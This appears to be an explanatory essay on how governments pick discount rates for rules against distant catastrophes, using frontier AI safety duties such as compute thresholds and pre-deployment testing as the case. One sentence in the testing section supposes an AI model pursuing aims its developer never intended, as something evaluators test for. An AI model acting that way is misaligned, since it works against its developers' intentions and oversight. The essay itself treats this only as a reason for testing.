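# Choosing a discount rate for rules meant to prevent distant or uncertain catastrophes, with frontier AI regulation as the test case

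## What does a discount rate do when a government appraises a safety rule?

A discount rate is the percentage by which the present value of a cost or benefit falls for each year it lies in the future. Governments need one whenever they compare money spent now with benefits that come later, whether from a railway, a flood barrier or the enforcement of a rule for chemical plants. The choice of rate matters most for long-lived problems such as climate change and nuclear waste, where the people who pay and the people who benefit may live a century apart. Lawmakers have begun to place safety duties on developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, in the hope of preventing accidents or misuse on a very large scale. These duties raise the same problem in a harder form, because developers start paying for them at once but nobody knows when the catastrophes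 they are meant to prevent would otherwise occur.

### What the appraiser adds up

Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on everything a rule would change to determine whether the gains exceed the losses. The costs are what firms spend on compliance, what the regulator spends on enforcement, and what people lose because a useful product reaches them late or never. The benefits are the harms avoided.

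The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal budgets and regulation, has long set out how American agencies should appraise policies. Under OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), analysts count only the difference that a policy makes. If AI developers would have run the same safety tests without a law, analysts exclude the benefits and costs of those tests when they appraise the law. The circular also directs analysts to focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and to report effects abroad separately. This could leave most victims of a catastrophe that crosses borders out of the headline figure, even before discounting.

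Many of the benefits of a safety rule are deaths avoided, which appraisers convert into money using the value of a statistical life (VSL). The name is misleading, because a VSL is the sum people will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to avoid one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this as the current figure, for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure with prices and also with real incomes, because richer people will pay more for safety.

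Most safety rules only make a harm less likely, so the appraiser works with expected values, multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For example, suppose a hypothetical rule costs $50 million today and cuts the probability of a single accident that would kill 1,000 people from 2% to 1%. At the transport department's VSL, those deaths would be a loss of $14.2 billion, so reducing their probability by one percentage point is worth $142 million. On these figures, the rule's expected benefit is nearly three times its cost. But the calculation does not yet account for when the accident would happen.

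### Present value

To bring a future sum back to today, the appraiser divides it by one plus the discount rate, once for every year of waiting. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study that the UK Treasury commissioned, write the formula this way:

PV = (expected benefits in year t − expected costs in year t) / (1 + r)^t

Here PV is present value, r is the discount rate and t is the number of years from now. The sum of the present values for every year is the rule's net present value, which counts in the rule's favour if it is positive and against it if it is negative. The fraction 1/(1 + r)^t is the discount factor, the present value of one dollar or pound received in year t.

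The rate in this formula is real, which means it applies to sums already adjusted for inflation. A nominal rate includes inflation. If a bond pays 5% a year and prices rise by 2%, the real return is roughly 3%. Either kind of rate works as long as the costs and benefits are in the same terms. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance that British officials follow, warns against adding the inflation rate to the discount rate. Discounting would be necessary even without inflation, because people may prefer good things sooner and because an extra pound probably matters less to a richer society later.

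The table gives discount factors for four real rates, each held constant throughout.

| Discount rate | 5 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 3% | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 7% | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.001 |

All four rates come from real guidance or advice. OMB prescribed 7% in 1992 as the base case for public investments and regulations. Freeman and Groom recommend 3% for ordinary British projects over the first 30 years, which builds on a rate of 2% for benefits that carry no risk. They recommend 1.5% for a small class of projects that protect society in disasters.

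Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% raises the present value of a benefit five years away by about a quarter. It multiplies the present value of a benefit 30 years away by about four, and one 100 years away by about 120. The effect grows with time because discounting compounds, like interest on a debt.

In the invented example, suppose the accident would come in year 5. The expected benefit of $142 million is then worth $129 million today at 2% and $101 million at 7%, so the $50 million rule passes at either rate. If the accident would come in year 100, the benefit is worth about $20 million at 2% and $160,000 at 7%, so the rule fails at either rate. The choice between the two rates changes the result only for dates in between. For an accident in year 30, the benefit is worth $78 million at 2% and $19 million at 7%, so the rule passes only at 2%. If the rule cut the risk by a tenth of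 a percentage point instead of a whole one, the expected benefit would be about $14 million before discounting, and the rule would fail at every date and every positive rate.

The example values a life saved in year 100 at today's VSL, although people in a century will probably be richer and willing to pay more for safety. If the VSL grows by 2% a year in real terms and the discount rate is also 2%, the two cancel, and the rule is worth $142 million whatever the date of the accident. At a 7% discount rate, the rule still fails if the accident happens in year 30 or year 100. HM Treasury gets a similar result by discounting effects on health and life at 1.5%, rather than the 3.5% it uses for most things, on the grounds that an extra year of life does not lose its worth as incomes rise. Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate health rate, convert health into money year by year and let its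 value grow. They expect almost the same answers if that growth is 2%. So two appraisers who quote very different discount rates for saving lives may still agree, depending on what each assumes about the future value of a life.

### Time, probability and risk

People often use "discounting" for three separate operations. Discounting for time adjusts a benefit's value for how late it comes, and would apply even if the benefit were certain. Multiplying by probability accounts for the chance that the benefit never arrives. The adjustment for risk is less obvious, and depends on the circumstances in which the benefit arrives.

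The most common mistake is to raise the discount rate because the harm seems speculative. An official who doubts that the accident in the example will ever happen might, to be cautious, use 7% instead of 2%. That cuts the value of preventing an accident in year 5 by about a fifth, and of preventing one in year 100 by more than 99%, even though she may doubt both accidents equally. If she thinks the harm is half as likely as the analysts do, she should halve the expected benefit at every date. Raising the rate is the right way to express doubt only when the doubt grows at a steady pace, as it does when there is a constant yearly chance that something will wipe out the benefit before anyone enjoys it. HM Treasury's 3.5% rate, for example, includes one percentage point for catastrophic and systemic risk.

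OMB illustrates the adjustment for risk with a gamble that has an even chance of paying $100 or nothing. Someone might accept a certain $45 instead, which economists call the certainty equivalent. The gamble's expected value is $50, which already accounts for the probability, so the person gives up $5 to avoid the uncertainty.

A society can spread the risks of many separate projects across its members, so the variability of any one project may matter little. OMB notes that it matters more how a project's results move with national income. A new toll road earns most in a boom, when people are well off and an extra dollar does them less good. A pandemic programme is most useful during a pandemic, when the economy may be collapsing and an extra dollar does a great deal of good. Two such projects could therefore differ in value even if they had the same expected benefit in the same year.

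An analyst can adjust for risk by replacing expected benefits with certainty equivalents or by adding a risk premium to the discount rate, but doing both counts the risk twice. In 1992, OMB preferred certainty equivalents for the special risks of particular projects. Freeman and Groom point out that either method can produce the same present value.

### Two AI rules and the problem of dating their benefits

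A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to an AI model. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. "Compute" here means the total number of arithmetical operations this takes, usually floating-point operations (FLOP), and does not measure the machine's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, reaching the European Union's threshold of 10^25 would take about 53,000 chip-weeks. Regulators like the measure because it is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training begins, and more compute tends to bring more capability, but it is a crude proxy for danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute as an even less direct guide to risk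 than a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide. Heim and Koessler therefore want thresholds to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny.

Pre-deployment testing is one form of that scrutiny. Before release, the developer or an outside evaluator examines the model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, because a law requires it or because the developer has agreed to it. The evaluator might check whether the model can carry out a computer attack with little human help, or whether it pursues aims that its developer never intended. Tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but they are harder to carry out and can't begin until a model exists. They prevent harm only if someone acts on a bad result by adding safeguards, restricting access or holding the model back. Most of the benefit of a compute threshold comes from the tests and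 other duties it triggers, so an appraiser who credits the same avoided accident to both the threshold and the tests counts it twice.

It is difficult to say when that benefit would occur. A road-safety rule starts to save lives in the year it takes effect, and crash records give a fair idea of how many. No comparable record exists for an AI catastrophe, and the harm that a test prevents could be two years away or twenty. Even if the date of the catastrophe were known, the loss would not fall in a single year, because a disaster that kills a great many people or permanently damages institutions causes losses in every later year too.

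Suppose a catastrophe two years from now would cost society $1 billion that year and every year afterwards, forever. An appraiser who counts only the first year's damage values it at $0.96 billion at a 2% discount rate and $0.87 billion at 7%, and may reasonably conclude that the rate hardly matters. An appraiser who counts every year's damage gets about $49 billion at 2% and $13 billion at 7%. Losses more than a century away make up about 14% of that total at the lower rate and about 0.1% at the higher one. Both appraisers place the catastrophe two years away, but their disagreement over how long its consequences last changes the estimate far more than the discount rate does.

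### Two ways of choosing the rate

Economists have two main ways to derive a discount rate. One, the time-preference approach, starts from how much weight society gives to consumption now compared with consumption later. Economists who use it generally convert that weight into a rate with the Ramsey rule, a formula that combines ethical judgments with expected economic growth.

The opportunity-cost approach bases the discount rate on what the same resources would have earned elsewhere. HM Treasury describes this as the return on funds left in the private sector instead of raised through borrowing or taxation. The rate is estimated from market returns, as when OMB took 7% from the pre-tax return on an average private investment.

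## How is a discount rate derived from ethical principles?

The Ramsey rule, the usual formula for the time-preference approach, goes back to Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. Saving makes people poorer today and their successors richer, so he needed a way to compare a pound consumed now with a pound consumed later. An appraiser needs the same comparison to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

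### From wellbeing to a yearly percentage

Let U(c) stand for the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c in a year. Assume that the population stays constant and that society's welfare, W, is the sum of every year's utility, with each year weighted a little less than the one before:

W = U(c₀) + U(c₁)/(1 + δ) + U(c₂)/(1 + δ)² + …

Here δ is pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing loses weight only because it comes later. If δ is zero, wellbeing counts equally in every year.

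Now suppose a government takes a small sum x from people today and uses it to give a small sum y to people in year t. The loss of welfare today is x times U′(c₀), where U′ is marginal utility, the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. The gain in year t is y times U′(c_t), divided by (1 + δ)^t. Welfare stays the same if the loss equals the gain, which means that

x/y = [U′(c_t)/U′(c₀)] × 1/(1 + δ)^t

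The left side is the discount factor, the most that society should give up today for each dollar it receives in year t. It is smaller if δ is higher, and also if people in year t are richer, because an extra dollar then does them less good.

To turn this into a yearly rate, economists usually assume that marginal utility falls by η per cent whenever consumption rises by 1%. The symbol η (the UK Treasury writes μ) is the elasticity of marginal utility. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, the ratio of marginal utilities is 1/(1 + g)^(ηt). Setting the whole expression equal to 1/(1 + r)^t gives 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η, which for small percentages is very close to the Ramsey rule:

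r = δ + ηg

At 2% growth, for example, consumption per person doubles in 35 years. If η is 1, an extra dollar will then do half as much good as it does now, so its value falls by about 2% a year. If η is 2, the extra dollar will do a quarter as much good, so its value falls by about 4% a year. Adding a δ of 1% gives a discount rate of 3% or 5%.

In Ramsey's problem, r was the return on capital, and the equation described a nation that saved the right amount. Freeman and Groom cite the economist Partha Dasgupta, who interprets the return on capital as the rate at which generations can exchange consumption and δ + ηg as the rate at which it is ethical for them to do so. The two rates can differ in a real economy, and appraisers who take the time-preference approach use the ethical one.

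### What each parameter implies

The parameters are easier to judge by the choices they imply. To test δ, Freeman and Groom imagine an economy without growth or risk, where a government can build a hospital today or an identical one much later. If δ is zero, the government should not care whether it gets the hospital today, in 140 years or in 1,000. If δ is 0.5%, one hospital today is worth about two in 140 years, and if δ is 1.5%, about eight. Indifference over 1,000 years sounds absurd, but probably in part because of doubts that the example rules out, such as whether anyone will be there to use the hospital.

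The equivalent test for η is the "leaky bucket", which economists associate with Arthur Okun. A government transfers money from one person to another who has half as much, and some of it is lost along the way. If η is 1, the transfer is worthwhile if less than 50% is lost. The limit is about 65% if η is 1.5, and 75% if η is 2. A high η therefore means a strong preference for helping whoever is poorer. If growth continues, the poorer people are those alive today, so a more egalitarian government discounts future money more heavily. If people were going to become poorer, g would be negative and the same preference would lower the discount rate.

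The growth rate has to be forecast, since no ethical theory can supply it. Freeman and Groom surveyed around 70 academics, officials and others for their review, and the median forecast was that British consumption per person would grow by 1.35% a year over ten years and 1% a year over a hundred. The higher η is, the more a forecasting error changes the discount rate. If η is 2, overestimating growth by one percentage point raises the discount rate by two percentage points.

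### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these parameters concerned climate change. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of its economics for the British government, argued for deep and early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, thought cuts should start smaller. Much of their disagreement came from the discount rate. The table gives the values each used in 2007, and two hybrids that swap only δ.

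| Parameters | δ | η | g | r | Present value of a $1 billion loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 million |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63 million |
| Nordhaus, with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18 million |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 million |

Stern would spend about 53 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same loss 100 years from now. Pure time preference (δ) has attracted most of the philosophical argument, but it accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between their discount rates and changes the present value by a factor of about four. The remaining factor of about 13 comes from Nordhaus's assumptions that growth (g) is faster and that the value of extra money falls more steeply as people get richer (η). The disagreement would matter much less for a loss five years away, since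 $1 billion would be worth $933 million today on Stern's parameters and $765 million on Nordhaus's.

They also disagreed about where the parameters should come from. Stern chose δ on ethical grounds. He thought wellbeing should count equally whenever it occurs, and set δ at 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. Nordhaus wanted parameters that together matched the returns people actually earn on capital. In effect, he solved the Ramsey rule for δ, which is 1.5% with a return of 5.5%, growth of 2% and an η of 2. He compared himself to a marine biologist, who can describe what sea creatures eat without approving of it.

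The comparison is not entirely convincing, because a government uses the discount rate to choose policies, whereas a biologist's description does not decide what the creatures will eat next. Freeman and Groom raise the more technical problem that a δ calculated as a remainder absorbs every error in the rest of the model, so a high figure might reflect impatience, taxes, risk or a poor growth forecast. They still think market returns are a useful check, because a government that uses a very different rate should be able to explain why. The 2023 version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate, uses a δ of 1% and an η of 1.5, both closer to Stern's values than before.

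### Should wellbeing count for less because it comes later?

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. The basic argument is that the time at which a person lives is not morally relevant. The philosopher Derek Parfit saw no reason why an injury should matter less because it happens in a hundred years, just as it does not matter less because it happens a thousand miles away. There may be good reasons to give a future harm less weight, such as doubt about whether it will occur or an expectation that the victims will be rich, but an appraiser can account for each of those separately.

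Most people are impatient in their own lives, and this argument allows that. Ramsey had spoken of discounting the distant future in an earlier talk to friends at Cambridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) cite the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that Ramsey was giving his personal discount rate in the talk and the public one in the paper. The economist Robert Solow drew the same distinction when he said that people assembled to decide for society should act as if δ were zero.

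One reply is that if society lasts forever and δ is zero, one unit of utility a year and two units a year both add up to infinity, so their totals can't be used to rank them. In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans set out conditions that a sensible ranking of endless futures might satisfy. One was that adding the same first year to two futures should not reverse their order. He found that a ranking could meet all his conditions only if δ was above zero.

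This is a difficulty for anyone who wants a complete ranking of infinite futures, but it gives little help in choosing a discount rate. Any positive δ would satisfy Koopmans's conditions, even one in a million, so his result cannot justify 1.5%. The problem also disappears if the future is very long but finite. Ramsey had avoided it in 1928 by assuming that enjoyment has an upper limit, which he called "bliss", and adding up how far each year falls short of it. That total can be finite even over an infinite future. John Broome, a philosopher who also favours impartiality between dates, pointed out an odd consequence of Koopmans's conditions, which can rank an endless future of almost no consumption above one with a decent level today and none afterwards.

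A more practical objection is that impartiality could require enormous sacrifices from people alive now. If investment is productive, every dollar saved today can benefit many later generations. Ramsey admitted that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. In his example, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300.

A simple model shows how much of this is due to δ. Suppose that all income comes from capital, which returns 4% a year, and that the economy grows only through saving. If people save a share s of their income, growth is 4% times s. Putting that into the Ramsey rule gives s = (4% − δ)/(η × 4%). With Stern's δ of 0.1% and η of 1, people should save 97.5% of their income, which is absurd. Raising δ to 1.5% lowers the figure to 62.5%, while raising η to 2 instead lowers it to 49%. So the objection counts against combining a near-zero δ with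 a low η, and someone who believes in impartiality can answer it by choosing a higher η, which gives more weight to the fact that future people will be richer. The model also exaggerates the problem, since real economies grow through new technology too.

The problem is milder for appraisers, because they judge small changes to an economy whose overall path they take as given. A government can use a δ of zero to assess one safety rule without agreeing to save half the national income. But it would still have to pay for every project that passed at the resulting rate, and there might be a great many. The philosopher J. Paul Kelleher would keep δ at zero and check separately whether the burden on the present generation is fair. Freeman and Groom worry that governments would not run such a check reliably, which is one reason they settle on a δ of 0.5%.

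The economist Kenneth Arrow objected to impartiality itself. He thought people may give some priority to themselves and those close to them while still owing something to everyone else. He quoted the ancient rabbi Hillel, who asked both "If I am not for myself, then who is for me?" and "If I am not for others, then who am I?" Most people accept giving some priority to their own families.

But a constant δ expresses this partiality poorly. Special concern depends on relationships, so it should drop sharply after the generations we know and then level off. At a δ of 1.5%, someone living in 2200 counts for less than a quarter as much as someone living in 2100, although both are strangers to us. Partiality might also justify a lower rate than the market's. People who save for their own children also benefit others who care about the next generation as a whole, but individual savers don't take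 that benefit into account. Frikk Nesje, an economist at the University of Copenhagen, estimated in 2024 that if concern for other people's descendants added 10–20% to the altruism people show through saving, the efficient discount rate would be about 20–40% lower than one calibrated by Nordhaus's method. The exact figures depend on his model.

Together, these replies make a reasonable case for a small positive δ, or for a separate limit on what the present generation must give up, but they do not come close to establishing a δ of 1.5%.

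### What experts recommend

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of over 200 experts, mostly economists, on long-term discounting. More than three-quarters found a risk-free rate of 2% acceptable, and 2% was also the median recommendation. The average was 2.27% in a working-paper version, with answers ranging from 0% to 10%.

The experts agreed much less about the parameters. For δ, the most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 1.1%. About 38% of answers were between zero and 0.1%. For η, the median was 1 and the mean about 1.35. Drupp and colleagues also found that most experts did not simply apply the Ramsey rule to their own parameters when they recommended a rate, which makes the agreement on 2% harder to interpret. People with different theories might have independently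 reached the same answer, or they might have had a sense of what rate is reasonable without deriving it from anything in particular.

Economists have no special authority on ethics, so Nesje and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put similar questions to philosophers who work on discounting and on justice between generations. The philosophers also strongly supported a 2% discount rate. Their median δ was zero, but the mean was 0.9%, so some must favour substantial discounting of future wellbeing. When they chose δ and η as a pair for use in DICE, the median view was a δ of 0.075% and an η of 1.25.

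Freeman and Groom rely mainly on these surveys for their δ of 0.5%, and both helped run the survey of economists. In their newer British survey, the median was again 0.5% across all respondents but 0.1% among the nine academic experts who answered. Any δ from zero to 0.5% would therefore have plenty of expert support.

### Why lives and money can need different rates

Ramsey warned readers to distinguish the rate for discounting utility from the rate for discounting money. The distinction makes a large difference for safety rules, whose main benefit is often lives saved.

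Suppose a year of healthy life brings someone as much wellbeing in 2056 as it does today. If people in 2056 are richer, an extra dollar will do them less good, so it will take more dollars to match that wellbeing. Under the assumptions behind the Ramsey rule, the money value of a healthy year grows at ηg. An appraiser who lets the value grow at ηg and then discounts it at δ + ηg is in effect discounting healthy years at δ.

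More generally, the effective discount rate for lives is roughly the discount rate r minus the growth rate of the VSL. If r is 3% and the VSL grows by 1.5% a year, lives are effectively discounted at 1.5%. Using the US transport department's VSL of $14.2 million, preventing a death in 100 years would be worth about $3.3 million today. An appraiser who discounted at 3% but forgot to let the VSL grow would value it at $740,000.

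The UK's separate 1.5% rate for health rests on this reasoning. Britain's headline rate was 3.5% until 2026, when the government lowered it to 3%, according to the University of York (2026). The old rate consisted of 0.5% for δ, 1% for risk and 2% for ηg. For health, the Treasury left out ηg, leaving 1.5%. British officials measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. They discounted the QALYs first, then converted the total into money at today's price.

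The method works as long as officials apply it only to QALYs. Freeman and Groom found that some of the experts they consulted were unsure whether the lower rate also covered health benefits already expressed in money. If an official took a VSL that was growing by 2% a year and discounted it at 1.5%, she would count the effect of rising incomes twice, and saving a life later would appear more valuable than saving one now. This risk is a good argument for their proposal to abolish the separate rate.

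Valuing lives this way also narrows the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus. If the value of a life grows at ηg, Stern would discount lives at 0.1% and Nordhaus at 1.5%. A death in 100 years would count for 90% as much as a death today on Stern's parameters and 23% on Nordhaus's, so the gap between them would shrink from a factor of 53 to a factor of four. For a catastrophe whose main harm is deaths, almost all of the remaining disagreement would be about δ. But if the VSL grows only as fast as income, Nordhaus's rate for lives would be 3.5% and the death would count for about 3%.

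### Weak points of the Ramsey rule

The rule uses a single number, η, to measure how much society dislikes inequality between generations, inequality between people alive at the same time, and risk. One number may not suit all three. For example, someone might accept large gambles with her own money and still support high taxes on the rich.

In 2019, Ben Groom and David Maddison estimated η for Britain in several ways, and Freeman and Groom report the results. The tax system implies an η of about 1.5, assuming it is designed to impose an equal sacrifice on every taxpayer. The response of national consumption to interest rates implies about 1.6, and the amount of insurance people buy implies about 2.2. An earlier study of life satisfaction gave about 1.3. Groom and Maddison could not rule out a single underlying value of about 1.5, which gives some support to the Ramsey rule's use of a single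 η.

Other evidence is less reassuring. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues (2025) used a model that separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to inequality over time. With the inequality parameter set at 1.5, they needed a risk parameter of about 7.3 to match the returns on risky investments. Decisions about foreign aid often imply an η below 1. A government that discounts with an η of 2 may therefore show more concern for people alive today, because they are poorer than their descendants, than it shows for the poor abroad when it sets its aid budget.

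The rule also offers little guidance on policies that affect how many people will exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* explains that Ramsey took the size of future populations as given. That assumption is sensible when evaluating a railway but questionable for a regulation meant to prevent human extinction.

Finally, someone has to choose δ and η, and it is not obvious who should. Critics call it "Government House" utilitarianism when officials apply an ethical theory that the public may not share. Dasgupta answered that "social ethics contains an irremediably democratic element". Freeman and Groom conclude that governments should publish their reasons for choosing each value instead of hiding them in a formula.

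Asking the public does not produce a clear answer either. In experiments with their own money over short periods, people can discount at around 30% a year, a rate that would make almost any long-term policy worthless. When researchers ask people to choose on behalf of society, the rates are usually much lower, often 1% or less, but one study from 2026 found a pure time preference of about 4%. If lives are discounted at δ alone, a δ of 1% makes a death in 100 years count 37% as much as a death today, and a δ of 4% makes it count 2% as much.

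## How is a discount rate read from markets?

An economist who takes the opportunity-cost approach looks up a market return instead of deciding how much future wellbeing should matter.

### The opportunity-cost argument

The hypothetical $50 million safety rule has an expected benefit of $142 million in year 30. Suppose that without the rule, AI developers would invest the $50 million and reinvest every year's return. At a real return of 7%, the investment would be worth $381 million in year 30. Avoiding the extra risk of an accident would be worth $142 million to people alive then, so they would be $239 million better off without the rule. At a return of 3%, the investment would be worth only $121 million, so the rule would be the better choice. Discounting makes the same comparison by shrinking the future benefit instead of growing the present cost.

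Freeman and Groom think that the British discount rate should measure time preference, but warn against ignoring market returns. In one example, a government bond pays £4 a year for ten years and then £100. If investors demand a 5% yield, the bond costs £92.21. Officials who discount at 3.5% would value the same payments at £104.45, so buying back each bond would appear to earn the government £12.24. By the same logic, a government with a much lower discount rate than private investors could justify nationalising every industry. Freeman and Groom also cite the economist Lint Barrage, who found that a government with a discount rate below the return on capital should also subsidise investment, to bring the market into line with its own view of the future.

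Another argument for market rates is that anyone can check them. The economist Deborah Lucas points out that nobody can observe ethical parameters such as δ and η, so a government that relies on them lets analysts who are barely accountable make much of the decision.

### Why there are two market rates

American appraisals have long used two rates, 7% from the pre-tax return on private investment and 3% from the return on government bonds. In 2003, OMB calculated that ten-year Treasury notes had yielded an average of 8.1% a year since 1973, while consumer prices had risen by 5.0% a year, leaving a real return of 3.1%. When OMB repeated the calculation for its 2023 draft guidance, the average real return over the previous 30 years had fallen to 1.7%. The final guidance used 2%.

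Taxes and risk account for most of the gap between the two rates. Suppose a company earns 7% on a new factory and pays two percentage points of that in tax. Its shareholders get 5%, part of which compensates them for the risk that the factory fails. A government bond would have earned them 3% with far less risk. If a rule prevents the company from building the factory, society loses the whole 7%, because the tax would have paid for public services. If the rule instead makes people cut back on holidays, the factory still gets built, and the 3% they could have earned by saving is a better guide to how they value consumption now against later.

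The market return on private capital is also too high a benchmark for most public projects, which carry less risk than the average company. Freeman and Groom estimate that investors would require a return about 1.9 percentage points above the risk-free rate for an average British public project. With a risk-free rate of 2%, the total is about 4%, roughly the real return that regulators currently allow private water companies.

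The 3% figure has a different weakness because it relies on past bond yields. A ten-year bond yield from 1996 reflects what investors expected for 1996 to 2006, and Freeman and Groom see no reason why those expectations should guide decisions about 2026 to 2036. A 30-year average is useful only if yields tend to return to the same level, and OMB did not test whether they do.

### The shadow price of capital

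Most rules displace some investment and some consumption, so neither rate is right for the whole cost. Economists' standard solution is to convert each dollar of lost investment into the consumption it would eventually have produced and discount everything at the lower rate. The conversion factor is called the shadow price of capital.

Suppose a dollar of capital earns 7 cents a year forever and its owners spend the return as it arrives. At a discount rate of 3%, that stream of consumption is worth 0.07/0.03, or $2.33. If $10 million of the rule's $50 million cost would otherwise have been invested and the rest consumed, the true cost is $40 million plus $23.3 million, or $63.3 million.

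| Method | Cost | Benefit if the accident is in year 30 | Benefit if it is in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, no correction | $50 million | $58.5 million | $7.4 million |
| 3%, with the shadow price | $63.3 million | $58.5 million | $7.4 million |
| 7% | $50 million | $18.7 million | $0.16 million |

Applying the shadow price raises the cost enough that the rule fails the cost-benefit test if the accident happens in year 30. But it raises the cost only once, whereas a 7% discount rate shrinks the benefit further with every year before the accident. If the accident happens in year 100, the ratio of benefit to cost is about 36 times higher with the shadow price than at 7%. Discounting at 7% would be right only if all the displaced money would otherwise have been invested and nobody would have spent any of the returns before the accident.

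James Broughel called the 7% rate "a crude rule of thumb" in *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*, his response to OMB's consultation on its 2023 draft. Broughel works at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and wants every appraisal to account for the lost return on capital. He notes that in 2003 OMB accepted the shadow price of capital as the correct method but told agencies to consult OMB before using it, and in practice agencies used 7%.

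The factor is hard to choose. OMB suggested 1 and 1.2 in its draft. At 1.2, the rule in the example would cost $52 million and still pass in year 30. Broughel objects that a factor of 1 assumes rules displace no investment, and that OMB reached 1.2 by leaving out the part of the return that compensates investors for risk and by underestimating how much of any extra income people save.

The assumption about saving matters enormously. If owners reinvest a share f of the return R, and s is the discount rate for consumption, the shadow price is

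(1 − f)R / (s − fR)

With R at 7% and s at 3%, the factor is 2.33 if owners reinvest nothing, 3.5 if they reinvest 20%, and 21 if they reinvest 40%. Broughel assumes they reinvest 80%, so displaced capital would have grown by 5.6% a year. Because this is faster than the discount rate, the formula no longer gives a finite answer. He concludes that with a discount rate as low as 1.7%, displacing even one dollar of investment would outweigh any finite gain in consumption, including the benefits of cutting carbon emissions.

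This conclusion depends on the dollar growing at 5.6% forever, which is impossible in an economy that grows more slowly. At that rate, $1 million would exceed the size of a $30 trillion economy growing at 2% in about 500 years. The shadow price is still the right way to combine the two rates, but an appraiser should show the result for several factors. She should also apply the shadow price to benefits, since an accident that destroyed power stations or factories would destroy capital too.

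### What government bonds pay now

The American and British governments both sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so the yields on these bonds are already real. *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German finance portal aktiencheck.de, provides the table's latest American figures, using data from the company Trading Economics. The British figures are from the Bank of England's yield curve, as Freeman and Groom report it.

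| Years to maturity | US, 23 November 2026 | UK, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.58% | – |
| 10 | 2.78% | 1.7% |
| 15 | – | 2.1% |
| 20 | – | 2.2% |
| 30 | 3.19% | 2.2% |
| 40 | – | 2.0% |

These yields are high by recent standards. The real yield on ten-year U.S. Treasury bonds at auction was 1.843% in November 2025 (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Auction Results*, 2025), 2.169% in May 2026 (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Auction Results*, 2026) and 2.903% by November 2026. The 30-year bond sold at 2.973% that August, the highest since 2001 (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). In Britain, a bond due in 2049 sold at 2.496% (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Britain sells inflation-linked bonds at highest real yield in 25 years*, 2026, in Arabic), up from 2.412% for a 20-year bond in September 2025 (Milliken, *UK sells inflation-linked bond with highest yield since 2001*).

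British real yields are somewhat higher than the table suggests when measured with the Treasury's choice of inflation index. The bonds' payments rise with the retail price index, but Treasury appraisals use a broader measure that usually rises more slowly. The gap averaged 0.2 percentage points a year from 1949 to 2025, and official forecasts put it at one point for 2027 to 2029.

A larger problem is that yields move quickly. According to *10 year real interest rate* (2026), a data page on multpl.com, the American ten-year yield fell as low as −1.07% in August 2021. An official who used the yield of the day would have valued the same $1 billion benefit, ten years away, at $1.11 billion then and $760 million in November 2026. Another *US-Anleihen* article (2026) on the same portal, using Federal Reserve data, describes a rise from 2.66% to 2.91% in four trading days. Yields rose because investors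 expected the central bank to raise interest rates, which has little to do with how a government should value safety in 2056.

Some governments have followed market rates even when they were negative. A Dutch review in 2020 recommended a risk-free rate of −1%. At that rate, avoiding a loss 100 years from now is worth 2.7 times as much as avoiding the same loss today. Freeman and Groom accept that a negative rate could be right if people expected to become poorer. But they would treat a long period of negative yields as a reason to review the discount rate, not to adopt those yields automatically.

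### Why market and Ramsey rates have moved closer

In the late 2010s, the British Treasury's Ramsey rule gave a risk-free rate of 2.5% while inflation-linked bonds had negative yields. Freeman and Groom now calculate a Ramsey rate of 1.875% and put the market rate at about 2%.

Most of the change came from the bond market. The Bank of England had been buying government bonds on a huge scale, and regulations had encouraged pension funds to hold them too. Both raised bond prices and so lowered yields. The bank's purchases matter much less today. Freeman and Groom, meanwhile, lowered the Ramsey estimate. They cut expected growth from 2% to 1.5% and raised η from 1 to 1.25. They also subtracted half a percentage point because people who fear a rare economic disaster save more as a precaution and so accept a lower return on a safe asset.

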